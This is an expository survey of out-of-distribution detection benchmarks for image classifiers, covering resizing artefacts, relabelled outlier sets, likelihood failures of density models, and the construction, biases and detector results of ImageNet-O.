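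TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

For example, a row of pixels with values 10, 12, 11 and 13 has a total variation of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A noisy row with values 10, 60, 5 and 70 has a total variation of 9,750. The smoothness score is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average for the training images.

They then made new versions of both sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The rotation detector learns without class labels by predicting how an image has been rotated and shifted.

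| Outliers | Smoothness score | MSP | Rotation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| LSUN, fixed | 44.1% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| ImageNet, original | 90.5% | 88.3% | 94.2% |
| ImageNet, fixed | 52.8% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 82.3% |

The smoothness score beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a trained classifier on both original sets, but was close to chance on the fixed sets. MSP lost only about three points on LSUN and one on ImageNet, so it had not depended much on the artefacts. The rotation detector lost 11.2 points on LSUN and 7.5 on ImageNet, and fell behind MSP on both.

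Tack and colleagues also changed which pictures the sets contain. They drew new samples from both collections and left out four ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as ambulance. The drops in the table may reflect the choice of pictures as well as the resizing. But the smoothness score's fall to near chance is hard to explain without the artefacts, since the score measures only variation between pixels.

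Some test sets are easy even when their images are resized correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a detector using only smoothness reached 85.9%, less than three points below MSP. A high score on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

#### Relabelling outliers by what they show

Treating every image from another collection as an outlier can also produce wrong labels. Tiny ImageNet includes six dog breeds, including Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, although dog is a CIFAR-10 class. Yang, Wang and colleagues relabelled the usual test sets to correct this in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They first counted all images from matching classes as normal, then searched the other classes for pictures that also contained a known object. This moved 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images to the normal side for CIFAR-10,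 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100.

Yang and colleagues tested three published detectors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with both sets of labels. MCD, the only one of the three to train on extra outliers, looks for disagreement between two classifiers. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal:

| Detector | FPR95, old labels | FPR95, new labels | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
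| ODIN | 0.5% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy score | 1.6% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.0% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to small differences between the sources rather than to what the pictures show. A calculation supports this conclusion. Suppose a detector separates the two collections perfectly but can't distinguish one Tiny ImageNet picture from another. With the new labels, 11,207 images are normal, and the detector has to accept 95% of them, or 10,647. It therefore accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 647 of the 1,207 relabelled ones, or 54%. It will also accept about 54% of the remaining Tiny ImageNet pictures, which is close to the results for ODIN and the energy score.

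However, the same imaginary detector would have an AUROC of 94.6%, and the real ones scored four to six points lower. The labels are therefore probably not the only difference between the two tests. The resizing artefacts could account for some of the gap if only the older images had them.

Yang and colleagues also used Tiny ImageNet's training images as an exposure set without removing images of CIFAR-10's classes. Ordinary outlier exposure then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 91.9%, because it trained the network to be unsure about some images of those classes. Their method, UDG, groups all the training images into 1,000 clusters by their features. If more than 80% of a cluster belongs to one known class, UDG adds the cluster's unlabelled images to that class. It treats the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, UDG raised accuracy to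 92.9% and lowered average FPR95 from 50.5% to 36.2% over six test sets, one of which was Tiny ImageNet itself.

Researchers still use the relabelled tests. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from December 2025, reports better results on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 versions. It points out that methods such as UDG treat every image they can't match to a known class as an outlier, which mislabels many images. Its own method applies two cut-offs to an energy score and discards the uncertain images between them.

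### Why density models prefer house numbers

A density model learns how likely each possible image is under the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that, for some pairs of data sets, these models give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, when they should give them a lower one. They trained Glow, a model that converts images into simple random noise through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.46 and SVHN's house numbers averaged 2.39. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

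Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The effect was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. When Glow is trained on the house numbers (SVHN) instead, it does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

A model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like its training data. Suppose it treats each of an image's 3,072 values as drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the image's density is −½ Σ x_i². This averages −1,536 for images like the training data and −384 for images with the same mean but half the standard deviation, so the second group has much higher density. A blank image, with every value at zero, has the highest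 density of all, although the model would almost never generate one because there are far more ways for an image to differ from the average than to match it.

Ahmed and Courville describe such a data set as one that "sits inside" another, with a similar mean and a lower variance. House numbers fit this description because they have less contrast and detail than photographs of animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues also attribute the difference to the means and variances of the data, together with the curvature of the model's density. Their mathematical analysis covers a restricted version of Glow whose steps stretch or shrink every image by the same factor. That version also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers, so the varying factor in ordinary Glow can't be the only cause.

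#### PixelCNN++ with outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem in PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and used its bits per pixel as the anomaly score. This is the negative log-likelihood of the image, nll(x), divided by the number of pixels. They then fine-tuned the model for two epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, using a margin loss for each pair of a training image and an outlier:

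max(0, number of pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

The loss is zero only if the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the training image's by at least one unit per pixel. If the training image's value is 9 units per pixel and the outlier's is 7, the loss per pixel is 1 + 9 − 7 = 3. Training then makes the training image more likely and the outlier less likely until the loss is zero.

These are the AUROCs on outliers that the model had not trained on:

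| Test outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Black-or-white noise in each channel | 44.2% | 56.5% |
| Blobs | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| SVHN | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| Places365 scenes | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| LSUN scenes | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Mean | 65.8% | 83.7% |

An AUROC of 15.8% means that the model ranked SVHN house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images in about 84% of pairs. Reversing the score would have raised the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2%, higher than with outlier exposure, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 100% to 0%. Outlier exposure improved or maintained the AUROC on every set.

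With the threshold set to catch 95% of house numbers, the model still wrongly flagged 86.9% of normal images, down from 98.8% before outlier exposure. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to the same collection reached an AUROC of 98.4% on SVHN, the house-number dataset.

### When a change in appearance should raise an alarm

Classifiers often work poorly when the appearance of their images changes, but the case for ignoring covariate shift assumes that they still work. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images that contain cars and compared their average precision across six collections. It averaged 53.4% on the collection used for training and 27.5% on the others. A warning about an unfamiliar source would have been useful, even though the images showed no new kind of object.

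Some systems also need to detect changes in their equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues list sensor failure among what anomaly detection should find, along with unknown diseases and new astronomical phenomena. A cracked lens or a misadjusted camera can make a classifier unreliable even when the images contain no new classes. Even Yang and colleagues, who relabel images by content in their tests, define OOD detection as covering covariate shift, semantic shift or both.

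Whether a detector should flag images from a new source depends on how well the classifier handles them and on what the operator does with an alarm. If an animal classifier still recognises dogs in pictures from a new camera, sending each picture to an expert wastes the expert's time. If the new pictures cause errors, someone should check the camera or retrain the classifier. An unknown animal and a dirty lens call for different responses, but a single anomaly score can't distinguish them.

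Separate monitors could detect camera problems and new kinds of objects. A smoothness score like the one in *CSI* may be reasonable for detecting a blurred or noisy camera, especially if the operator averages it over many images. It is poor at detecting new animals, scoring only 52.1% on CIFAR-100. A test of a camera monitor should therefore include changes in appearance, while a test for new objects should keep the image source as constant as possible.

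## How ImageNet-O was built

Before Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on outliers made for other purposes, usually random noise, computer-drawn blobs, close-up textures and Places365 scenes. Some of these can be detected from local pixel statistics alone, as Ahmed and Courville had shown with a one-pixel model for the CIFAR-10 test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted outliers that show new objects but otherwise look like ImageNet photographs. To their knowledge, ImageNet-O was the first OOD test set made for ImageNet models.

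### From 14 million images to 2,000

The construction had three steps:

1. The researchers downloaded ImageNet-22K and deleted the images of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.
2. They ran a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, on the remaining images and kept those that it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
3. They picked out 2,000 high-quality images by hand.

ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for T-Rex, so the first step leaves pictures of T-Rex in the pool. Suppose the ResNet-50 gives one of these pictures a 95% probability of being a triceratops, but gives no class more than 30% for another. The second step would keep the first picture and drop the other. Some images in the finished set are further from any ImageNet-1K class, such as those of the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green coating on weathered copper).

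The second step uses the MSP, so it selects the images that are hardest for an MSP detector. The paper doesn't give a numerical cut-off for high confidence.

Deleting 1,000 classes by name doesn't remove every picture of a known object. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) filtered the same collection for another benchmark in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They found a bear class that includes ImageNet-1K's brown bears, and a second class for hens with a different identification number. The people choosing ImageNet-O's final images had to catch such cases.

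The normal images come from 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. These 200 classes cover most of its broad categories and include triceratops, goldfish, umbrella, pizza and volcano.

Some of these classes often appear in the same photograph, such as medicine cabinet and pill bottle, or eraser and pencil sharpener. A classifier may split its probability between two correct answers, which makes a normal image look like an outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided these classes in ImageNet-A, their companion classification test, but kept them in ImageNet-O. Part of ImageNet-O's difficulty may therefore come from its normal images, although the paper doesn't test this.

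### Why the outliers come from the larger ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-22K because its images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's but cover thousands of other subjects. This let them change the objects without changing the kind of photograph. They infer from the shared collection process that the two datasets have similar low-level statistics, but don't report measuring them.

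Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, they warn that outliers collected outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K may bring a covariate shift that a detector can exploit. One of their examples is ImageNet-OOD, a later test set drawn from ImageNet-21K, so the same concern applies to ImageNet-O. The shift is probably much smaller than the one between ImageNet and a collection of textures, but ImageNet-O's shared origin with ImageNet-1K doesn't guarantee that there is none.

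### The rule against training on ImageNet-22K

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that models tested on ImageNet-O be trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They say the test becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, because the outliers come from that collection. A network that has learned T-Rex as a class, for example, can recognise it without any general ability to notice unfamiliar objects.

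The rule also restricts outlier exposure. ImageNet-O comes from the same pool of images as the Tiny ImageNet classifier's exposure set. Using that pool as the exposure set for a full ImageNet classifier would train it on the test images, labelled as outliers. Even without the 2,000 test images, the pool would still contain other pictures of the same kinds of objects.

The more common practice of pretraining on the larger collection and then fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K does not make ImageNet-O trivial. When Hendrycks and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, its AUPR rose only from 16.2%, about chance level, to 21.9%. Res2Net-152, which has a different design, reached 23.9% without the extra data. Fine-tuning replaces the output for T-Rex with outputs for the 1,000 standard classes, so the network can no longer label an image as T-Rex, even if its features still distinguish the animal.

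Pretraining seems to matter more for newer networks. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested two similar vision Transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. With MSP, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an AUROC of 81.9% on ImageNet-O, and the one trained only on ImageNet-1K had 63.7%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap. Even the pretrained network accepted 64.9% of the outliers when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of normal images.

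By 2026, researchers often used ImageNet-O with models that break the rule. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised classifiers, five of which had trained on ImageNet-21K. One of those five, EVA02-L, accepted only 18.0% of ImageNet-O's outliers with the best of 21 detection methods. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how well the model would detect objects missing from all of its training data.

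### ImageNet-A and images with altered pixels

ImageNet-A tests whether a classifier can recognise objects that it was trained on, whereas ImageNet-O tests whether it is unsure about objects that it wasn't:

| | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| What the images show | Objects outside ImageNet-1K | Objects from 200 ImageNet-1K classes |
| ResNet-50's mistake | High confidence in a known class | The wrong class |
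| Desired response | Low confidence | The correct class |
| Number of images | 2,000 | 7,500 |
| Main sources | ImageNet-22K | iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo |

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each picture. They removed the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They limited each kind of mistake to 15 images so that common confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, would not dominate. They made the final selection by hand. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, the later filters cut these to 1,452, and the researchers chose 80.

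Hendrycks and colleagues call the images in both sets natural adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail, and most research makes one by altering an image. The attacker starts with an image x of class y and looks for a small change δ that increases the classifier's loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

If ε is small enough, a person can't see the change. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, the researchers searched existing photographs for ones that already caused errors, instead of changing pixels to cause them.

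One argument for studying such images is that a real attacker can often submit any picture, so they don't need to hide a small change in a particular one. Protection against small pixel changes also doesn't necessarily help with natural images. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images got 2.2% of ImageNet-A right, while a model trained to resist small pixel changes got 1.7%.

### What adversarial filtration removes and what it adds

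Adversarial filtration means keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody had used it for image tasks before, but researchers were already building language benchmarks this way. In HellaSwag, for instance, a model must choose the most plausible ending for a short passage. Zellers and colleagues (2019) had a language model write the wrong endings and repeatedly replaced those that a classifier could easily distinguish from the real one. This made it harder for a model to find the right answer from superficial patterns in the wording.

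The abstract of the 2021 conference version by Hendrycks and colleagues gives a similar aim for the image sets, which is to limit spurious cues. Suppose many outliers have a plain white background, which makes the ResNet-50 less confident. The filter then discards most of those outliers, so a detector can no longer do well just by looking for white backgrounds. But the filter removes only cues that lower this network's confidence. If the background affects the network's internal features but not its confidence, the images stay in the test and another detector can still exploit the cue.

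Filtering also favours images that trigger the weaknesses of the model used as the filter, since these are more likely to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A and found that classifiers often rely on colour, texture or background. One network labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. They suggest that reliance on some of these cues may also explain the errors on ImageNet-O.

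ImageNet-O is therefore a collection of hard cases, and a score on it doesn't estimate how often a classifier will fail in use. It contains roughly one in 6,000 of the images left after the first step. The researchers kept only some of the images that had fooled the network, so that fraction isn't a failure rate either.

#### Why the errors partly carry over to other networks

A simple model predicts a second network's average confidence on the chosen images. Suppose each network's confidence on unfamiliar images is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two networks' scores are linearly related with correlation ρ. If the chosen images average s for the filtering network, they average ρs for the second.

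With s = 2 and ρ = 0.7, the second network's average is 1.4. The second network is much more confident about these images than about unfamiliar images in general, but less confident than the filtering network is. A test can therefore be hard for many networks and still be biased against the one used to select its images.

### Whether the test is tied to ResNet-50

Galil and colleagues call ImageNet-O strongly biased, because its definition of a hard outlier depends on one network, ResNet-50, and one confidence measure, the softmax probability. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on it. All the others did better than ResNet-50, and many did quite well. They think a model's performance on ImageNet-O doesn't reflect its true ability to detect new classes.

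The main reply is that the images are also hard for networks that were not used to select them. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, DenseNet-121, a network with a different pattern of connections, had an AUPR of 16.1%, slightly below chance. The vision Transformer DeiT-base, which has no convolutions (the small sliding filters that ResNets use), reached 24.8%, which is clearly above chance but still low.

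Unlike in Galil and colleagues' results, ResNet-50 was not the worst model in the original paper. It scored 16.2%, while ResNet-18 scored 15.2% and SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 15.3%. This is possibly because Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for their tests, whereas Galil and colleagues used publicly available networks. If the public ResNet-50 was also used to filter the images, the selection may have lowered the score of that trained network more than the scores of other networks with the same design. This explanation is tentative, also because the two papers use different measures, AUPR and AUROC.

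ImageNet-A gives further evidence of both effects. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 were close to chance on ImageNet-A, so ResNet-50's errors carried over to them. Among more accurate models, small gains in ordinary accuracy went with large gains on ImageNet-A. There was no such bend on the other natural test sets whose images were collected separately from ImageNet's. The choice of filter thus seems to determine how accurate models must be before the test starts to separate them.

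#### The same method in object detection

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, applied adversarial filtration to networks that locate and label objects in a scene. They used one such network, EfficientDet-D7, to find 43,860 photographs with confident mistakes, and human annotators kept 7,934 of them. The table compares mean average precision, a measure of how well a network finds and labels objects, on these images and on the standard MSCOCO validation set:

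| Network | MSCOCO | Filtered images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7, the filter | 53.4 | 13.6 | 74.5% |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 69.6% |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 71.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 59.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36.3% |

RetinaNet was not used to select the images, but its performance dropped almost as much as that of the filter, EfficientDet-D7, so the two models shared many errors. The selection still seems to have put EfficientDet-D7 at a disadvantage, because it beat the smaller EfficientDet-D4 on MSCOCO but did worse than D4 on the filtered images.

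Lau and colleagues conclude that newer networks are no more robust than older ones on these images. The choice of filter weakens that conclusion, because the test images were selected using the mistakes of the network that was strongest on MSCOCO. The same caution applies to comparisons between a ResNet-50 and other classifiers on ImageNet-O.

#### Bias towards some detection methods

The filter could also favour some detection methods over others, because it selected images that MSP handles badly. Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on one network and measured the gap between the best AUROC and the average. The gap was 14.4 points on ImageNet-O, 10.5 on textures and 5.6 on OpenImage-O, a set of 17,632 outliers they built without adversarial filtration. They interpret a large gap as a sign that scores on a test set are easier to improve.

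On ImageNet-O, MSP reached 57.1%, while a method called Residual reached 81.6%. Residual ignores the class probabilities and measures how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features. Part of the gap could arise because ImageNet-O's images were selected to be hard for MSP. However, Residual also beat MSP by 17.9 points on textures, which no classifier had filtered, so the filter can't explain all of its lead on ImageNet-O.

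Wang and colleagues mainly criticise a different feature of earlier test sets, their reliance on a predefined list of tags. If a set covers a narrow range of subjects, a method can do well by suiting those subjects. For OpenImage-O, they therefore started with Flickr photographs collected without such a list. Labellers compared each photograph with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked as most likely, and the set includes only images that at least two of them agreed were outliers.

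### Hard tests without a fixed filter

Galil and colleagues keep the idea of hard outliers but choose them separately for each model. For every class in the larger ImageNet that passes their checks, they measure the model's average confidence on 150 images and reserve 50 others for testing. They sort the classes by this average and form groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels of difficulty. This avoids using one network to choose hard outliers for all the others, but two models may be tested on different classes at the same level.

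Some classes are hard for every network. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble. Such errors help explain why images selected with one network often fool another.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used mistakes in ImageNet-1K's labels. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a known class. Annotators checked these using image searches and a language model's descriptions, and confirmed that 655 showed only objects outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

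EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these images as normal, compared with 18.0% of ImageNet-O's, even though no one used a classifier's confidence to select them. They are not a random sample of unfamiliar objects either, because the people who first checked ImageNet's labels had accepted each one as a known class. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed of dog or a similar instrument.

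## What detectors score on ImageNet-O

The first detectors tried on ImageNet-O did little better than guessing. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, list scores for 27 networks. Nearly all are ImageNet classifiers scored with the MSP. The measure is AUPR with outliers as the positive class, so guessing scores 16.67%. Some of the results from 2021 are:

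| Network | AUPR |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, wide version | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

Ten of the 27 scored below chance, and none reached 25%.

### What a score at chance level means

A network's confidence can help detect unfamiliar objects even when its score on ImageNet-O is near chance. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on near outliers that no classifier had filtered, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.0%. On ImageNet-O, the ResNet-50 filter has already removed most of the outliers that MSP can catch. A score just below chance means that the network is slightly more confident on the remaining outliers than on ordinary photographs of known classes, at least among the images where its confidence is lowest.

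AUPR depends heavily on the images flagged first. Wang and colleagues tested MSP on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K, and measured an AUROC of 57.1%, which is above chance. But with the cut-off set to flag 5% of normal images, the detector flagged only 3.1% of the outliers. In a test with 10,000 normal images and 2,000 outliers, those rates would give 500 false alarms and about 60 correct ones, a precision of about 11%. This is probably because ImageNet-O's filter discards outliers that receive low confidence but leaves the difficult normal images in place.

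### Which changes helped in 2021

Deeper networks scored higher. ResNet's AUPR increased from 15.2% with 18 layers to 18.0% with 152, rising above chance somewhere between 50 and 101 layers. ResNeXt, which splits each layer's filters into groups, scored 17.6% with 50 layers and 19.6% with 101, and a wider version reached 20.5%. Squeeze-and-excitation, a form of attention that rescales features according to the whole image, added 1.3 points to ResNet-50 but only about 0.7 to each of the two deeper ResNets. Res2Net, whose blocks process an image at several scales, scored 3.3 points higher than the ordinary ResNet with 50 layers and 5.9 points higher with 152.

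The three sizes of DeiT, a vision Transformer, scored 17.4%, 20.9% and 24.8%. The middle size has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50, which scored 19.5%, so the Transformer's lead at similar size was small. DeiT's training also uses heavy data augmentation, such as blending pairs of images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation hardly helped on ImageNet-O, but they didn't test DeiT's full training recipe on another network.

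All these networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so extra data can't explain the gains. Making different mistakes from the ResNet-50 that filtered the images could also raise a network's score, but that can't fully explain the gains either. AlexNet's design is very different from ResNet-50's, yet it scored lower, while the deeper ResNets have the most similar designs and scored higher. Better architectures therefore seem to help, but the benefit is small, and with one score per network, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

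#### Pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-50 on the scene collection Places365. Scene classifiers seem to learn different features from object classifiers, so they might make different errors. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the network's AUPR was 14.9%, lower than the 16.2% without pretraining.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised AUPR to 21.9%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the network may have trained on the same photographs it later had to flag. Hendrycks and colleagues give the improvement less weight for this reason. A cleaner experiment would first remove the classes found in ImageNet-O from the pretraining data.

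Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining improved detection on the researchers' own graded benchmark, and on the easier levels it helped more than distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another. But the benchmark's outliers also come from ImageNet-21K, so this comparison has the same problem.

#### Other ways to score the images

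Changing the detector did not help in 2021. A ResNet with an extra output branch for confidence scored 14.3%, about two points below MSP. Using the maximum logit, which skips the softmax, lowered DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised the wide ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten networks, the maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP. A ResNet-50 also trained to predict image rotations still scored 16.2%.

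Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN because its settings require tuning on outliers, and outlier exposure because its developers had not got it to work on full-sized ImageNet images. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), Srivastava, Jain and Thigle later compared a wider range of methods, including generative models and detectors with prior access to the outliers. Such access makes the task much easier, so those detectors belong in a separate ranking.

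### Detectors that use a network's features

Later methods made more progress by using the features computed before the final layer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* that extreme feature values make a detector unreliable because they are rare in training. Their method, BATS, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ that a batch normalisation layer stores for each feature. It limits each feature to the range from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, then computes the energy score. For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, a value of 5 becomes 2.

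On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, BATS cut the average share of outliers accepted from 58.2% to 27.1% across four collections of plants, scenes and textures. Zhu and colleagues report that it also beat existing methods with natural adversarial examples as the outliers.

Wang and colleagues give detailed ImageNet-O results for a related method, ReAct, which limits only unusually high values. They also tested three detectors that measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. Besides Residual, these are Mahalanobis, which measures the distance from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary, and their own method, ViM, which adds the residual to the energy score:

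ViM score = α × residual + E(x)

The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. In the table, BiT has trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the vision Transformer ViT-B/16 has also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. "Accepted" is the share of outliers accepted along with 95% of normal images:

| Detector | BiT, AUROC | BiT, accepted | ViT, AUROC | ViT, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.1% | 96.9% | 81.9% | 64.9% |
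| Energy | 63.6% | 96.4% | 90.5% | 41.3% |
| ReAct | 67.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 42.6% |
| Residual | 81.6% | 65.5% | 88.2% | 47.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.4% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 37.0% |
| ViM | 83.9% | 61.5% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

With BiT, all three distance-based detectors did far better than the others. A classifier's final layer keeps only the information it needs to tell known classes apart. A picture of a T-Rex can match triceratops on that information but still have other unusual features, which the residual can detect.

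With ViT, the energy score came within about two points of the best AUROC, so the choice between outputs and features mattered much less than with BiT. The two networks differ in both design and pretraining, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. Even the best detector on BiT accepted more than 60% of the outliers.

### Vision-language models

CLIP was trained on images paired with text. It classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class, using the similarities as logits, and needs no training on ImageNet. MCM is a version of MSP that takes the softmax of these similarities.

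In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-O with all 1,000 classes as normal. MCM had an AUROC of 79.5% and accepted 75.9% of the outliers. Their own score, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a gap of 3, while logits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give a gap of only 0.4. LogitGap raised the AUROC to 81.5% and lowered the share of outliers accepted to 72.0%.

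Fine-tuning CLIP on a few ImageNet pictures per class did not reliably help. With one picture per class, CoOp, which learns text prompts, had an AUROC of 78.6%, and ID-Like, which also learns prompts for artificial near outliers, had 69.8%. With four pictures per class, CoOp had 79.8% and ID-Like had 68.4%.

#### Adding names for unknown objects

CLIP can also compare an image with the names of objects outside the known classes. A method called NegLabel scores an image by the share of its total similarity that falls on the known names. If "T-Rex" is one of the extra names, a picture of a T-Rex should match it, leaving a much smaller share for "triceratops".

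Rozumnyi and colleagues tested different lists with eight vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP. These are the average shares of ImageNet-O accepted as normal:

| Extra names | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 60.8% |
| Words from WordNet | 57.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, written by GPT-5.4 | 53.4% |
| Both lists | 47.6% |
| Correct names of the outliers | 19.0% |

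The last row shows that the models can separate most of these images from the known classes when given the right words, but the method isn't usable as a detector because nobody knows the names of the outliers in advance. WordNet is also the source of ImageNet's class names, so it contains the names of ImageNet-O's objects. But NegLabel keeps the words least like the known classes, which may remove the names needed to detect the hardest outliers.

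### Results for recent classifiers

By September 2026, large classifiers detected most of ImageNet-O. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks. The table gives the best result for each measure, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal:

| Network | Training before ImageNet-1K | AUROC | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 91.5% | 38.4% |
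| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 93.2% | 32.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 93.6% | 31.9% |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million unlabelled images | 93.4% | 30.6% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1.7 billion unlabelled images | 92.6% | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 94.7% | 22.7% |
| EVA02-L | Self-supervised, then ImageNet-21K | 95.8% | 18.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best of 21 detectors requires knowing how each performs on the test outliers, which someone deploying a classifier would not know.

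The two DINO models never trained on ImageNet-21K's labels, and only a final layer learned the ImageNet-1K classes. They still did about as well as ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, so a network doesn't need to have learned the outliers' class names to detect them. However, the DINO models' huge training collections may contain photographs similar to the outliers, or even the outliers themselves. Model size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because EVA02-L, with 305 million parameters, accepted far fewer outliers than DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion.

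ImageNet-O remains hard for ResNet-50, even with the best of the 21 detectors. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced ImageNet-O, recommends training only on ImageNet-1K, but the comparison includes no recent design trained that way. It therefore doesn't show how much of the progress would remain without the additional data.

#### Difficulty compared with other test sets

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same detectors on ImageNet-O, 13 other existing test sets and a new one of their own. Among the 14 existing sets, ImageNet-O was the second hardest for ResNet-50, behind SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-21K classes chosen to resemble the known ones, but only the eighth hardest for EVA02-L. This difference would be expected if the filter had made ImageNet-O especially hard for ResNet-50. Part of it may also arise because several of the other sets contain many known objects, which a stronger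 network recognises and accepts.

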